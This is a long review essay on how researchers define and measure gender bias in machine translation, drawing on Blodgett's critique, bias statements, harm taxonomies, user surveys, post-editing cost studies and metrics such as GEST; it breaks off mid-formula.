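Many papers on embeddings warned that stereotypes might enter software that screens job applicants, then measured the stereotypes without examining any such software. In all, 16% of the papers named an immediate representational harm alongside a more distant allocational one. Blodgett and colleagues objected that such papers use an imagined hiring decision to justify studying a stereotype, as if the stereotype did not matter by itself.

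Blodgett and colleagues found no apparent moral concern in 32% of the papers. One of their examples is *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, which states that skewed training data cause errors and that translations are better for sentences about men. Most readers could think of a reason why this is unfair, but Blodgett and colleagues wanted authors to state their reason, however obvious it seems, because authors who work on the same task may have different reasons without noticing.

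They illustrate this with two MT papers. Cho and colleagues worried that a gendered translation of a neutral Korean sentence inserts social bias and "might offend the users who expect fairer representations". Here the fault is guessing a gender at all, and the people affected are users. Stanovsky and colleagues instead objected to models relying on irrelevant stereotypes, writing that training data "encode stereotypes not relevant for the task" and that models pick up the correlations anyway. They did not say in that passage who is harmed.

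The two conceptions require different fixes. A developer could achieve what Cho and colleagues wanted by training a system to use neutral wording everywhere, but that system would fail WinoMT, where neutral wording is wrong for a person called "he" or "she".

### Three recommendations

Blodgett and colleagues first recommended that researchers read the literature outside NLP on language and social hierarchies. Sociolinguists, for example, study how beliefs about a way of speaking turn into beliefs about its speakers. Campaigners for "gender-fair" language hope that more equal ways of writing about women and men will make their social standing more equal. Blodgett and colleagues concluded from such work that representational harms deserve attention in their own right, even if researchers don't link them to a further harm, such as a hypothetical employer's unfair decision.

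Their second recommendation was that authors state which behaviours of a system are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. The third was to start from the experiences of the communities a system affects, and to question the power technologists have over them. This includes asking whether anyone should build the system.

They tested the recommendations on research about African-American English. Several papers had shown that standard language tools work less well on this variety. Others had shown that programs for detecting offensive posts rate it as more offensive. These papers raised the concern that moderators might remove more posts by its speakers, that other people might think worse of the variety, and that speakers might have to change how they write. But none of the papers drew on research about the long history of treating African-American English as "bad" English. Blodgett and colleagues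 argued that this history makes the ratings an injustice as well as a technical fault.

### The bias statement

The Workshop on Gender Bias in NLP put the second recommendation into practice in 2020 by asking authors to include a "bias statement" in their papers. In *How to Write a Bias Statement*, Hardmeier, Costa-jussà and colleagues (2021) explain that authors should name the type of harm, who suffers it, and the values behind that judgement. Authors should also consider what their definition of bias might overlook. The workshop did not prescribe a form for the statement, but it assigned each paper a reviewer from the humanities or social sciences who paid particular attention to it.

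Hardmeier and colleagues give a bad example, which says that biased embeddings can lead to biased systems and "contribute to social injustice". It doesn't specify who is harmed or how. Their good example says that coreference systems are harmful if they treat gender as fixed and binary, because they "erase or exclude non-binary or transgender people". Readers can dispute this claim, and can also check whether a proposed remedy helps these people.

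They also reprint a complete statement by Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas, who studied how embeddings associate professions with gender. In it, Basta and colleagues argue that these associations perpetuate stereotypes about what women and men can do, and that removing them would help systems counteract existing imbalances. Caliskan and colleagues thought nearly the opposite, that developers should leave the associations in the embeddings and control how systems act on them. The statement makes this disagreement visible, which a score alone would not have done.

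The workshop's papers have come to include statements of this kind. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025), an MT study written for the sixth workshop, has one that takes its categories of harm from Savoldi and colleagues.

### Naming the harms of translation

Savoldi and colleagues placed a bias statement near the start of their 2021 review of MT. In it they mentioned definitions of bias as the psychologists' heuristics, divergence from an expected value and the shortcuts of neural networks, without arguing that any of these was mistaken. They then adopted Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias as systematic and unfair discrimination. They reasoned that the errors the other definitions describe can have social effects, and that millions of people use MT every day, so research on bias has to be ethical as well as technical.

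They apply the definition by taking a particular behaviour of a system, considering what could happen when people use the system, and naming the harm that might follow.

| Harm | Example in translation |
|---|---|
| Under-representation of people in the text | Most of the women in a text become men, or a non-binary person gets a gendered form |
| Under-representation of the writer or speaker | A woman's words about herself come out in the masculine, or lose her way of expressing herself |
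| Stereotyping | "Teacher" becomes feminine and "lecturer" masculine |
| Lower quality of service | A woman who translates her biography has to correct the masculine forms |

The first three are representational harms and the last is allocational. Savoldi and colleagues treat MT itself as a resource, so a system that takes more of a woman's time than a man's gives her less of that resource. This version of allocational harm doesn't depend on a hypothetical employer, because the wrong words directly create the extra work.

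They cite research on discrimination and self-esteem to explain why representational harms matter, and describe how these harms can spread beyond the person concerned. For example, someone who searches for a female scientist and reads an automatically translated page that gives her masculine job titles may not notice the mistake because the wording is fluent. Readers may also take the dominant group's way of speaking to be the correct or prestigious one.

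Separating the harms shows why one remedy may not be enough. Costa-jussà and de Jorge trained a system further on Wikipedia biographies with equal numbers of masculine and feminine references. The system produced more feminine forms, which reduces under-representation, but the method worked less well on WinoMT sentences that go against stereotypes. Savoldi and colleagues, discussing this study, point out that biographies portray men and women differently, which equal numbers cannot correct.

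They also matched earlier MT studies to the harms each one addresses. Blodgett and colleagues had already classified several of the same studies, including these three.

| Study | Motivation, according to Blodgett and colleagues | Technique, according to Blodgett and colleagues | Harms, according to Savoldi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prates and colleagues | Vague or unstated | Stereotyping | Under-representation, stereotyping |
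| Cho and colleagues | Questionable correlations, other representational harms | Questionable correlations | Under-representation, stereotyping |
| Stanovsky and colleagues | Stereotyping, questionable correlations | Stereotyping, other representational harms, questionable correlations | Under-representation, stereotyping |

The classifications differ partly because Savoldi and colleagues asked what harm could result from the behaviour a study measures, regardless of what its authors intended. As a result, they attributed a purpose to the study by Prates and colleagues, where Blodgett and colleagues could find none. They also gave identical labels to the studies by Cho and colleagues and Stanovsky and colleagues, which Blodgett and colleagues had used to show how far two conceptions of bias can differ.

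The two groups also disagree about how to classify unequal performance. Blodgett and colleagues count it as representational harm when a system works less well for some people. Savoldi and colleagues count a difference in the quality of service as allocational harm, and they apply this to the study in which Vanmassenhove and colleagues compared translations of male and female speakers. Blodgett and colleagues found only four papers that measured or reduced allocational harm, but they would have found more if they had counted unequal performance as allocational.

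### Two cases in which the verdict changes

A statistical preference for one gender may harm no one. Suppose that, in sentences that don't state gender, a system translating into Spanish makes "neighbour" feminine 70% of the time and "passenger" masculine 70% of the time. If bias is any departure from an even split for a given word, the system is biased in both cases. But there is no obvious stereotype that neighbours are women, and the people in the test sentences are invented. On Savoldi and colleagues' definition, these percentages alone don't make the system biased.

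Savoldi and colleagues discuss a real case that is less clear. A method developed by Webster and colleagues found nouns that language models tend to assign to one gender, such as "fighter", which tends to be masculine. Savoldi and colleagues quote Blodgett's later thesis, which says that such correlations are "not sufficient to identify them as normatively undesirable". They recommend checking whether a preference matches an existing harmful association or gives some users worse service. Making "fighter" masculine could support the idea that women are weak. The preference for "passenger" may look harmless in a test, but it could give a woman worse service when she uses the system to write about her own journey.

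Conversely, a system can look fair because the test leaves some people out. A system that follows "he" and "she" perfectly would get every WinoMT sentence right, show no gap between men and women, and pass Manna and colleagues' test with pairs of pronouns. It could still be unable to translate a sentence about a non-binary person without presenting that person as a man or a woman. Savoldi and colleagues would call this under-representation, because non-binary people do not appear in the system's translations.

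Hackenbuchner and colleagues tested something close to this in early 2025. They used DeepL, Google Translate and two language models, GPT-4o and EuroLLM, to translate 30 sentences such as "The assistant finished their work" into four languages. They counted masculine and feminine translations as incorrect, since "their" means that the person is non-binary or that the gender is unknown. In Greek, German and Spanish, no system translated more than 7% of the sentences neutrally.

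Most Dutch job titles can refer to people of any gender, which should have made Dutch easier. GPT-4o's Dutch translations were neutral 70% of the time, but the other systems reached only 0, 7 and 17%. Most Dutch translations of similar sentences without "their" had been neutral. Adding the pronoun lowered that share because the systems often translated it as *zijn* ("his") or *haar* ("her").

A moral definition may not be the only kind that can detect this fault. Saunders and colleagues had already added sentences with "they" to WinoMT in 2020, and the accuracy gap between those sentences and the rest is as easy to calculate as the gap between sentences about men and women. But someone first had to decide that non-binary people belonged in the comparison, and Savoldi and colleagues found no other MT study that had included them.

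### Objections about measurement and politics

A definition based on harm is harder to apply than one based on word counts. Researchers can count how often a system writes *el panadero*, the masculine form of "the baker", for a woman, but they have no comparable way to measure how much the word affects her confidence or a reader's opinion of women. Savoldi and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks only roughly capture representational harms, and that research on MT was still confined to laboratory tests.

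Asking authors to say who is harmed can tempt them to assert harms they have not shown. The statement by Basta and colleagues, which the workshop offered as a model, links stereotypes about professions to a difference in confidence between men and women, and links that difference to a pay gap. Their study measured associations in embeddings, but not confidence or pay. The statement is therefore open to much the same complaint that Blodgett and colleagues made about imagined hiring software.

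A second objection is that whether something counts as a harm may depend on the researcher's politics. Hardmeier and colleagues acknowledge that naming a harm is a judgement "based on the values we hold". Researchers with different values could disagree about whether the same masculine translations of "engineer" harm women. The Gradient's *What does it really mean for an algorithm to be biased?* similarly warns that, without a formal theory of bias, optimists can find contrived reasons why an algorithm is unbiased, and pessimists can demand that it satisfy contradictory measures.

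Danks and London, whose work Edenberg and Wood discuss, suggest a neutral alternative in which "bias" means any deviation from a standard, whether statistical, legal or moral. A bias can then be harmless or even useful. Edenberg and Wood think this weakens public criticism, because if every deviation is a bias, no system can be free of it, and a company could dismiss calls for unbiased algorithms "as if people were calling for round squares".

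That argument concerns the consequences of a definition, and a neutral definition could be clear even if it were unhelpful to campaigners. A better reply is that someone has to choose the standard. Crawford made this point about Google's image results for "CEO", which the company adjusted after they had shown almost entirely men. She asked, "whose idea of neutrality is at work?" If neutral means the world as it is, the standard includes the effects of past discrimination. The dispute between the workforce standard and parity is also about which standard to choose, so a more exact formula can't settle it.

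Precise definitions may also rely on value judgments. Traag and Waltman (2022), in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness*, define bias as "a direct causal effect that is unjustified". "Direct causal effect" is a technical term, but applying the definition also requires someone to decide which effects are justified.

Even the causal half of Traag and Waltman's definition depends on which effect a researcher looks for. If a system translating into French writes the masculine *je suis heureux* for everyone, the writer's gender has no effect on the wording, but it does affect whether the wording is correct. Under this definition, a researcher who studies the wording will find no bias, while one who studies its correctness may find some.

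The reply is less convincing for cases like the baker called "she", where the source text shows which gender is correct. Here researchers make value judgments only when they decide which groups to compare and how to combine the errors. Savoldi and colleagues describe the usual method, comparing average accuracy between groups, as one value-laden option among others. But the number of errors about women does not depend on anyone's politics, and critics are right to want a definition that preserves this common ground.

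If a bias statement keeps the measurement separate from the judgement, readers who reject the judgement can still use the measurement. Farkas and Németh, for instance, could have written that a translation does harm when it makes the labour market look more segregated than it is. A reader who preferred parity could then reject that reasoning and still use their counts of "he" and "she". Blodgett and colleagues ask only for this kind of statement in their second recommendation. Their first and third also require a view of social hierarchies and of technologists' power, so the objection about politics applies mainly to those two.

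People also disagree less about some cases than others. Edenberg and Wood draw on the philosopher John Rawls to argue that people who persistently disagree about justice can still largely agree about clear wrongs. A woman who has to correct *heureux* every time she writes about herself has a complaint that people with different politics can recognise. There is less agreement about an invented engineer called "he", because it is unclear whether this harms anyone.

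Evidence about how people experience these translations would help with the less obvious cases, but there was very little of it in 2021. Savoldi and colleagues knew of only one project on how language technology affects people's everyday lives that included MT. It was an online survey about gender-inclusive language models.

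## Asking the people affected which translation is right (2018 to 2026)

On 6 December 2018, Google stopped choosing a single gender for some ambiguous translations. Kuczmarski (2018) announced in *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* that people who typed the Turkish *o bir doktor* on the website would see both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor". They would also see feminine and masculine translations of single English words, such as "surgeon", into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish.

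Before Google Translate began showing both feminine and masculine translations, it tended to use the masculine for words like "strong" and "doctor" and the feminine for "nurse" and "beautiful". In *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (2018), Google Research called such translations biased because the system's choices reflected inequalities in society. Google could have tried to correct them by aiming for equal numbers of masculine and feminine translations, or by matching the share of women among doctors. Instead, it showed both versions, acknowledging that the Turkish sentence has two correct translations and that nothing in it favours either, and left the choice to the user, who may know the doctor.

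More balanced training data would not have had this effect. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024) points out that removing the skew from a dataset or model does not enable a system to offer several correct translations. Developers have to build it to do so.

### More people, more versions

Pairs of masculine and feminine translations leave out anyone who is neither a man nor a woman. Kuczmarski wrote that Google was already thinking about non-binary gender, but Savoldi and colleagues noted in their 2025 review that Google Translate and DeepL still offered only masculine and feminine alternatives.

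Vanmassenhove and Monti (2021), in *gENder-IT*, tagged the words for people in 694 English sentences from TED talks as female, male or ambiguous, and examined how many Italian translations each sentence needed. Of the 950 tags, 622 (65%) were "ambiguous", partly because they did not accept a first name as evidence of gender. But only 148 sentences (21%) needed more than one translation, because Italian does not mark gender everywhere. For example, "I'm really tired of this thing being called New Jersey" needs two, because "tired" is *stufo* for a man and *stufa* for a woman, while "Why did I send her home?" needs only one, since Italian can drop the word for "I".

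As with the professor and the kid, each person whose gender Italian marks doubles the number of versions a sentence needs, so *n* people need 2ⁿ versions and four people need 16. With a non-binary form as a third option, four people would need 3⁴, or 81. Savoldi and colleagues write that realistic sentences can have over ten versions, which makes it hard to design a usable interface.

Producing the list is also difficult. Vanmassenhove gave 50 of these sentences to ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, and asked for every possible gender alternative. It got 16 of the 50 entirely right. In half of the sentences a valid alternative was missing, and the missing one was always feminine. In others, ChatGPT changed more than it should have. For "My mother had been left behind in the camp", it gave four versions, about a mother, a father, a brother and a sister. The model is several generations old, so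 these figures are only of historical interest, but even a perfect list of 16 translations would be a lot to read.

A program can instead ask the user about each person, so four people require four questions rather than 16 translations. Fairslator, an add-on for translation systems from 2022, detects ambiguities in the source, asks the user to resolve them and rewrites the translation to match. *The past and future of Fairslator* (Měchura, 2026) reports that it works from English into German, French, Czech and Irish, and that the University of Vienna is now supporting a new open-source version.

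Měchura wants the tool to catch every "arbitrary, unjustified decision" that a system makes about a person, including the choice between a polite and a familiar "you". This amounts to another definition of bias, one that doesn't need an expected share of masculine forms. Under it, a translation is biased if the system had no grounds for its choice, so "she is a doctor" would be as biased a translation of the Turkish as "he is a doctor".

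### Wordings that avoid the choice

A translator can sometimes avoid gender altogether. In gender-neutral translation, the translator uses existing words that assign no gender to the person. Some speakers also use new forms, which in Italian include the schwa (ə) as a word ending. These are four ways of saying "I'm tired of it":

| Type of wording | Italian |
|---|---|
| Masculine | *Sono stufo* |
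| Feminine | *Sono stufa* |
| New form | *Sono stufə* |
| Neutral rewording | *Non ne posso più* ("I can't take any more") |

In Italian, *tutta la cittadinanza* ("the whole citizenry") can replace the masculine *tutti i cittadini* ("all the citizens"). Vanmassenhove and Monti wrote in 2021 that the schwa (ə), a gender-neutral ending, was neither widespread nor part of standard Italian.

The last two rows serve different purposes. Neutral wording avoids assuming anyone's gender, and many readers will not notice it. A schwa is conspicuous, which some non-binary people want because it makes their identity visible. Women in countries with gendered languages have also campaigned for visibility through feminine job titles, which neutral wording removes. A woman and a non-binary person could therefore object to the same neutral sentence because it hides their gender.

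*Hi Guys or Hi Folks?* (Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues, 2023) introduced GeNTE, a benchmark for gender-neutral translation into Italian. It contains 1,500 English sentences from the European Parliament, each with a gendered and a neutral Italian translation. A system should translate neutrally when the English leaves a person's gender ambiguous, as it does in 750 sentences, and use masculine or feminine forms in the other 750, where the gender is clear. A system that always translated neutrally would therefore fail half the test, as would one that never did.

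A survey on how people perceive and use neutral language informed the design. The texts are also formal institutional writing, which *GFG -- Gender-Fair Generation* (2024), a paper that reuses the benchmark, describes as the context where neutral language is most accepted. According to *A Prompt Response to the Demand for Automatic Gender-Neutral Translation* (2024), the neutral translations also had to be fluent enough that readers would not find them intrusive. These choices are sensible for parliamentary speeches, but they do not show that Italians would want the same wording in a novel or a text message.

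*Mind the Inclusivity Gap* (2025) extends the benchmark to German, Spanish and Greek, and marks every gendered word that a neutral translation would have to replace. In the ambiguous half, most of these words are masculine forms for mixed groups or unknown people, taken from the European Parliament's own translations. The benchmark therefore marks for replacement words that the original translators considered normal usage. Vanmassenhove and Monti took a middle position on such masculines. They accepted *i bambini* for "the kids" when the children's gender is unknown, but also listed *le bambine* (girls) as an alternative.

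A source text may state a person's gender without showing which title that person wants. Beatrice Venezi, an Italian conductor, asked the presenters of the Sanremo song festival to call her *direttore d'orchestra*, the masculine title, rather than the feminine *direttrice*. Vanmassenhove and Monti mention her request when they explain that some Italians, including some women, feel that a feminine title lowers a profession's prestige. Others see masculine titles for women as a central example of sexism in Italian. If the English said "she", a test like WinoMT would mark *direttore*, the title Venezi asked for, as an error.

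### A survey without a consensus

Some people use neopronouns, which are newly coined pronouns such as "xe" and "ey". Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues (2023), in *What about em?*, tested how commercial systems handle them and then asked queer people what the systems should do. They started with translation because, in an earlier survey by Dev and colleagues, queer respondents had seen more potential for harm in MT than in other language technologies and had named pronouns as particularly sensitive.

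The test used 164 English sentences, such as "Liam lost xyr phone". They covered "he", "she" and "they", two sets of established neopronouns, and newer sets based on a noun, an emoji and a number. Google Translate, Bing and DeepL translated the sentences into Danish, French, German and Italian. Google Translate and Bing also translated them into Farsi. Native speakers then judged the translations.

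Unfamiliar pronouns could damage the translation of the whole sentence. Only half of the Italian translations of sentences with "they" were grammatical. The share of translations that kept the meaning of the English, including the pronoun, was up to 47 percentage points lower for unfamiliar pronouns than for "he" and "she". When systems translated an established neopronoun instead of copying or omitting it, they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. They copied the number-based pronoun into the translation in 74% of cases.

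Lauscher and colleagues did not automatically count copying a pronoun into the translation as an error. Someone who uses "xe" in English might want to keep it in Italian or prefer an Italian form, and neither grammar nor statistics can determine which. They therefore surveyed affected speakers of several languages, 149 in a preliminary study and 49 in the main one.

The respondents used different pronouns, both in English and in their other languages, and had different preferences about how a translation system should treat those pronouns. Lauscher and colleagues found "no clear consensus" and recommended settings that users can adjust. A fixed list of equivalents would not be enough, because two people who both use "xe" in English may want different translations in Italian. With only 49 respondents, the survey cannot establish how common each preference is, but it does show that a single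 rule would not suit everyone.

### What a masculine default costs

Most complaints about gender bias concern masculine forms used for women, and researchers can study the consequences of these forms without asking people about their preferences. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024), in *What the Harm?*, measured how much work it takes to correct them. They had 88 people edit Google Translate's translations from English into Italian, Spanish and German. Seventy-four were professional translators, and 14 were Italian high-school students with intermediate English.

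Participants received English sentences with their translations and were told to make the person in each translation either a woman or a man, and otherwise to fix only what was essential. Each row of the table covers 250 sentences. One participant edited each sentence as feminine and another edited it as masculine, so familiarity with the sentence could not make the second edit quicker. Each participant did equal amounts of feminine and masculine editing.

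| Editors and language | English sentences | Time in hours (feminine / masculine) | Edit rate (feminine / masculine) | Sentences changed (feminine / masculine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, Italian | Biographies, gender stated | 2:58 / 2:11 | 8.2 / 5.2 | 142 / 83 |
| Professionals, Italian | Speakers about themselves | 2:33 / 1:27 | 8.1 / 3.2 | 226 / 58 |
| Professionals, Italian | Biographies, ambiguous | 2:38 / 0:57 | 16.5 / 5.5 | 243 / 70 |
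| Professionals, Spanish | Biographies, ambiguous | 2:13 / 1:13 | 14.9 / 5.8 | 242 / 93 |
| Professionals, German | Biographies, ambiguous | 2:12 / 0:30 | 15.6 / 2.5 | 228 / 40 |
| Students, Italian | Biographies, ambiguous | 2:08 / 0:29 | 13.2 / 1.8 | 242 / 38 |
| Average | | 2:27 / 1:08 | 12.7 / 4.0 | 221 / 64 |

The edit rate is the number of changes per 100 words of the finished translation. (The paper misprints the masculine rate for German, but its averages imply 2.5.) On average, the feminine versions took slightly more than twice as long and needed 3.2 times as many edits. The paper's summary rounds the 3.2 up to "four times".

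The gap was smallest where the English stated the person's gender, but even there the feminine versions took 36% longer, so Google Translate was still using masculine forms for some women despite their pronouns. The gap was much larger for ambiguous sentences, where a masculine form does not contradict the English. By this measure, most of the bias is in translations that contain no error in the ordinary sense. This supports the complaint of the woman whose "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureux*.

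The students worked faster than the professionals and made fewer changes, mostly correcting only the gendered words. Their figures may therefore be the best estimate of the effect of gender alone. They needed about seven times as many edits for the feminine versions as for the masculine ones.

Savoldi and colleagues also estimated what a customer would pay for the 5,629 words of Italian text that professionals had edited. Some agencies charge according to how much editing a translation needs. At typical prices, they would charge €202.63 for the feminine versions and €177.30 for the masculine ones, a difference of 14%. Other agencies charge by the word, so the customer would pay €177.30 for either version, and the translator would not be paid for the additional editing the feminine one needs.

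The 14% depends on the price bands, because the price per word rises when the edit rate passes 10, and the feminine average was 10.9. Two of the three Italian samples had feminine rates of about 8, so a customer who ordered only those would have paid the same for both genders. The time and the number of edits are better evidence of unequal service than the price.

The researchers then checked whether automatic scores could have predicted the extra effort. For each sentence, they compared the translation with a feminine and a masculine reference translation and took the difference between the two BLEU scores. This difference had a correlation of −0.19 with the difference in edit rate and −0.18 with editing time. (A negative correlation is expected, since better translations should have higher BLEU scores and need fewer edits.) Squaring −0.19 gives 0.036, so the automatic scores accounted for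 less than 4% of the variation in extra edits between sentences. Editing time and edit rate correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.54.

Two other general measures of translation quality gave similar results. These results are a good reason not to use such scores to estimate how much a system inconveniences women. They are weaker evidence against tests that count correctly gendered words, because BLEU rates the wording of the whole sentence and was already known to reveal little about gender. Single sentences are also hard for any automatic measure to score.

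The study has other limits. Every test sentence required a choice of gender, as sentences in biographies and CVs often do, so the gaps would be smaller in many other texts. Savoldi and colleagues tested only one system. They left out neutral and non-binary forms because some translators know these forms better than others, which would have made the editing times hard to compare.

The participants also followed instructions about which gender to produce, rather than correcting texts about themselves. The study therefore shows how much extra work it takes to get feminine forms, but not how many people want them. Most of those people are probably women, though anyone who deliberately uses feminine forms for people in general would face the same extra work.

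### How rarely researchers have asked

Studies like these are unusual. Of the 133 papers in the 2025 review by Savoldi and colleagues, 40 used human judgements or experiences to assess bias. In 27 of the 40, people, often expert linguists, evaluated a system's output. An evaluator can confirm that *panadero* is masculine without being asked whether anyone objects to the translation. Twelve were surveys of people the technology might affect. In just one, by Gromann and colleagues, community members helped direct the research, as Blodgett and colleagues had urged in 2020.

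The review also found that 105 of the 133 papers treated gender as binary, and that most of these did not explain what they meant by gender. All 12 surveys, by contrast, deal with non-binary language. The most studied fault in the field is the use of masculine forms for women. Researchers have counted these forms in dozens of papers, but the review found no survey devoted to what women and men think of them.

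More recent work has only partly changed this. In the proceedings of the *3rd Workshop on Gender-Inclusive Translation Technologies* (2025), the organisers named three trends among the papers: more use of large language models to evaluate and reduce bias, more attention to non-binary language outside English, and the use of tools that examine the inside of a model. One paper used a language model to judge whether translations are gender-neutral. The organisers listed much the same trends in 2026.

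The 2026 workshop did include an audience study. *Dutch audience perceptions of human and machine-translated pronouns* (Daems, Van Hee and Van Muylem, 2026) asked Dutch speakers about Cal, a non-binary character in the Netflix series *Sex Education* who uses "they" in English. Dutch has no standard equivalent. Where "they" was the subject of a sentence, Netflix's translators mostly used *hen* and sometimes *die*. ModernMT, a machine translation system, used the plural *ze* all 19 times, with plural verbs, as if Cal were several people.

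Seventy-seven people rated the pronouns in general. They preferred *die* and *hen* to the plural (*zij* in its stressed form), with no statistically significant difference between *die* and *hen*. People over 35 rated *hen* slightly above the other two, and people with a favourable view of gender-fair language were especially critical of the plural. Earlier research had found the plural acceptable for referring to people in general, so the right translation of "they" may depend on whether it refers to anyone or to a particular non-binary person.

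Each participant also watched a 90-second scene with one of the three pronouns in the subtitles. Among the 46 who remembered which pronoun they had seen, ratings of the subtitles did not differ significantly between pronouns. On the questions about how the subtitles referred to Cal, *die* had the highest average and the plural had the lowest, but only ten of the 46 had seen the plural. Pronouns may matter less to viewers than they say, or the sample may have been too small to detect a difference.

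Most of these viewers were not non-binary. Six gave their gender as "other" and two preferred not to say, while 27 described themselves as queer. The study therefore measures what an audience finds acceptable, which is useful to a broadcaster. But a non-binary viewer has a different stake in seeing a character like Cal turned into a plural, and a majority of other viewers cannot decide for them whether that translation is right.

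### What follows from disagreement

Surveys may be better at ruling out translations than at identifying a single correct one, because people who disagree about the best translation may still agree about bad ones. In the Dutch study, participants' general ratings clearly put the plural last but did not settle the choice between *die* and *hen*. Savoldi and colleagues similarly observe in their review that people can agree that it is harmful to misgender someone or to assume that doctors are men, and still want different solutions.

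Their results will also go out of date, so developers who took their standard from a survey would have to keep repeating it. Vanmassenhove and Monti described the schwa as a marginal form in 2021, and someone who repeated their work in ten years might find it either common or forgotten. In the keynote *Dynamic Concepts — Static Machines* (2026), Katta Spiel of TU Wien argued that there is a basic mismatch between rigid machines and changing concepts such as gender.

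The disagreement among Lauscher and colleagues' respondents is a good argument for personal settings. A woman could set her gender once, and the system would write *heureuse* whenever she translated "I am happy" into French. Venezi could choose *direttore*. A non-binary Italian could choose between a schwa and neutral wording. This seems close to a full solution for people who write about themselves, because they would be choosing the words that describe them.

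A user setting works less well when the user writes about someone else. If a man who dislikes the schwa translates an article about a non-binary singer who uses it, his settings would produce the wording he prefers, and the singer would have no say. If the singer's preference should come first, the system needs information about the singer, which the user's settings don't supply. The user may not have that information either. A reader of the Finnish sentence about the doctor can't answer Fairslator's question if the doctor is a stranger, and if the doctor is invented, the question has no answer.

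Settings also create a privacy risk. Savoldi and colleagues warn that a personalised system may store sensitive information about gender or encourage users to reveal it. They add that some providers already adapt their language models to users' past conversations. A system that used those conversations to work out a user's gender would be guessing, like one that infers gender from a first name or the pitch of a voice. It would not need to guess if the user had stated a preference.

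Users of language models can already write instructions about gender in their prompts, but they have to know that a problem exists. Someone who translates into a language they can't read may never notice that the system has referred to them as a man.

The system also needs a default for people who have not chosen. If the default is masculine, women have to find the setting and most men do not. This repeats the inequality that the correction study measured, although each woman would do the work once rather than in every text. If the system asks everyone before it translates, the work is equal, but many users will have to answer a question they find unnecessary.

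## Judging a system when the source gives no gender (2023 to 2026)

A system that returns one translation and has no information about the user's preferences must pick a gender even when the source doesn't give one. From 2023, several research groups defined bias specifically for this situation. They mostly accept that neither "he" nor "she" is wrong in a single ambiguous case, so any bias must lie in a pattern across many translations, but they disagree about which patterns count as bias.

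Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, call it an error if an Italian translation changes a gender that the English source makes clear, and a bias if it assigns a gender that the English leaves open. A linguist tagged the people in the gENder-IT sentences by hand, along with the gendered words in translations by two systems, TowerInstruct and mBART.

| What the translation did | Category | TowerInstruct | mBART |
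|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine became masculine | Error | 8 | 25 |
| Masculine became feminine | Error | 0 | 2 |
| Open became masculine | Bias | 215 | 221 |
| Open became feminine | Bias | 35 | 29 |

When the English was clearly feminine and the translation used a gendered word, TowerInstruct got the gender wrong in 7% of cases and mBART in 22%. When the English left the gender open, 86% of TowerInstruct's gendered translations and 88% of mBART's were masculine. Rescigno and colleagues accept that each of those masculine translations is correct. Their evidence of bias is the asymmetry between TowerInstruct's 215 masculine translations and its 35 feminine ones, which they compare to Kahneman's idea of a consistent deviation in one direction. The deviation seems to be from an even split, although they do not argue for that standard.

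The label "bias" also covers the 35 feminine forms, which are not evidence of a masculine default. One of them is in TowerInstruct's translation of "No, you're still dry, you're just being nice", which is wrong whatever the person's gender because the same "you" is feminine in the first half (*asciutta*) and masculine in the second (*il bravo*).

### A masculine default is not a stereotype

A reader cannot tell from a total such as 215 to 35 whether a system translates everyone as masculine or reserves the feminine for certain subjects. *Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) measures the two tendencies separately. Its benchmark, GEST, has 3,565 English sentences in the first person, such as "I am emotional". In Slovak, this has to be *Som emotívny* for a man or *Som emotívna* for a woman.

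Professional translators wrote the benchmark's sentences to fit 16 stereotypes, seven about women (for instance, that they are beautiful or weak) and nine about men (for instance, that they are leaders or rational). Gender experts helped draw up the list. The benchmark therefore covers much more than occupations, which most earlier tests relied on.

For each stereotype, the researchers calculate the share of sentences that a system translates in the masculine. If *p*ₘ is the average share for the stereotypes about men and *p*_f the average for those about women, the two scores are

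stereotype rate: f_s = pₘ − p_f

masculine rate: fₘ = (pₘ + p_f) / 2

A system that always uses the masculine has *p*ₘ = *p*_f = 1. Its masculine rate is 1, the maximum, but its stereotype rate is 1 − 1 = 0, because the subtraction cancels the rate of masculine use that both groups of sentences share. A system that uses the masculine for every stereotype about men and the feminine for every stereotype about women has a stereotype rate of 1, but its masculine rate is 0.5, which makes it look perfectly balanced on that measure.

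Pikuliak and colleagues tested four systems on up to nine Slavic languages, which gave 32 combinations. All 32 had a positive stereotype rate, and all but one, Amazon Translate in Russian, used the masculine more often than the feminine. In 31 of the 32, sentences about beauty were the most likely to be feminine. Sentences about leadership and professionalism were the most masculine.

The systems with lower masculine rates tended to have higher stereotype rates. Part of the reason is arithmetic. Since *p*_f = 2fₘ − *p*ₘ, the stereotype rate equals 2*p*ₘ − 2fₘ, and since *p*ₘ cannot exceed 1,

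f_s ≤ 2(1 − fₘ)

A system with a masculine rate of 0.9 can have a stereotype rate of at most 0.2, while one with a masculine rate of 0.7 can reach 0.6. A system that hardly ever uses the feminine must therefore have a low stereotype rate, so Pikuliak and colleagues advise comparing stereotype rates only between systems with similar masculine rates. A system need not reach its maximum, but many of the 32 combinations came close, which means that nearly all their feminine forms were in sentences that fit a stereotype about women. Cho and colleagues had warned of this problem in 2019, when they cautioned against treating more "she" as an improvement.

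The stereotype rate also depends on the researchers' list of stereotypes. Systems used feminine forms more often when translating sentences for "men are sexual" than when translating the other sentences about men. Pikuliak and colleagues suspect that the systems had learned from texts that sexualise women. The score counts these sentences among the stereotypes about men, so a system that follows the opposite stereotype gets a lower stereotype rate.

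### One pattern, two standards

GEST needs no employment figures because it compares a system's behaviour on one group of sentences with its behaviour on another. In *Assumed Identities*, Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) returned to outside standards and used both of the usual ones. They argue that a single translation of "the doctor" as masculine or feminine is neither biased nor unbiased in isolation. They judge the pattern across translations, using parity to test "normative correctness" (how a system ought to behave) and the workforce standard to test "predictive accuracy" (how well it reflects the world).

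They apply one formula to both. If a system uses gender *g* in a proportion *p* of its translations, and the reference standard is *r*, then

GRAPE = (p − r) / r

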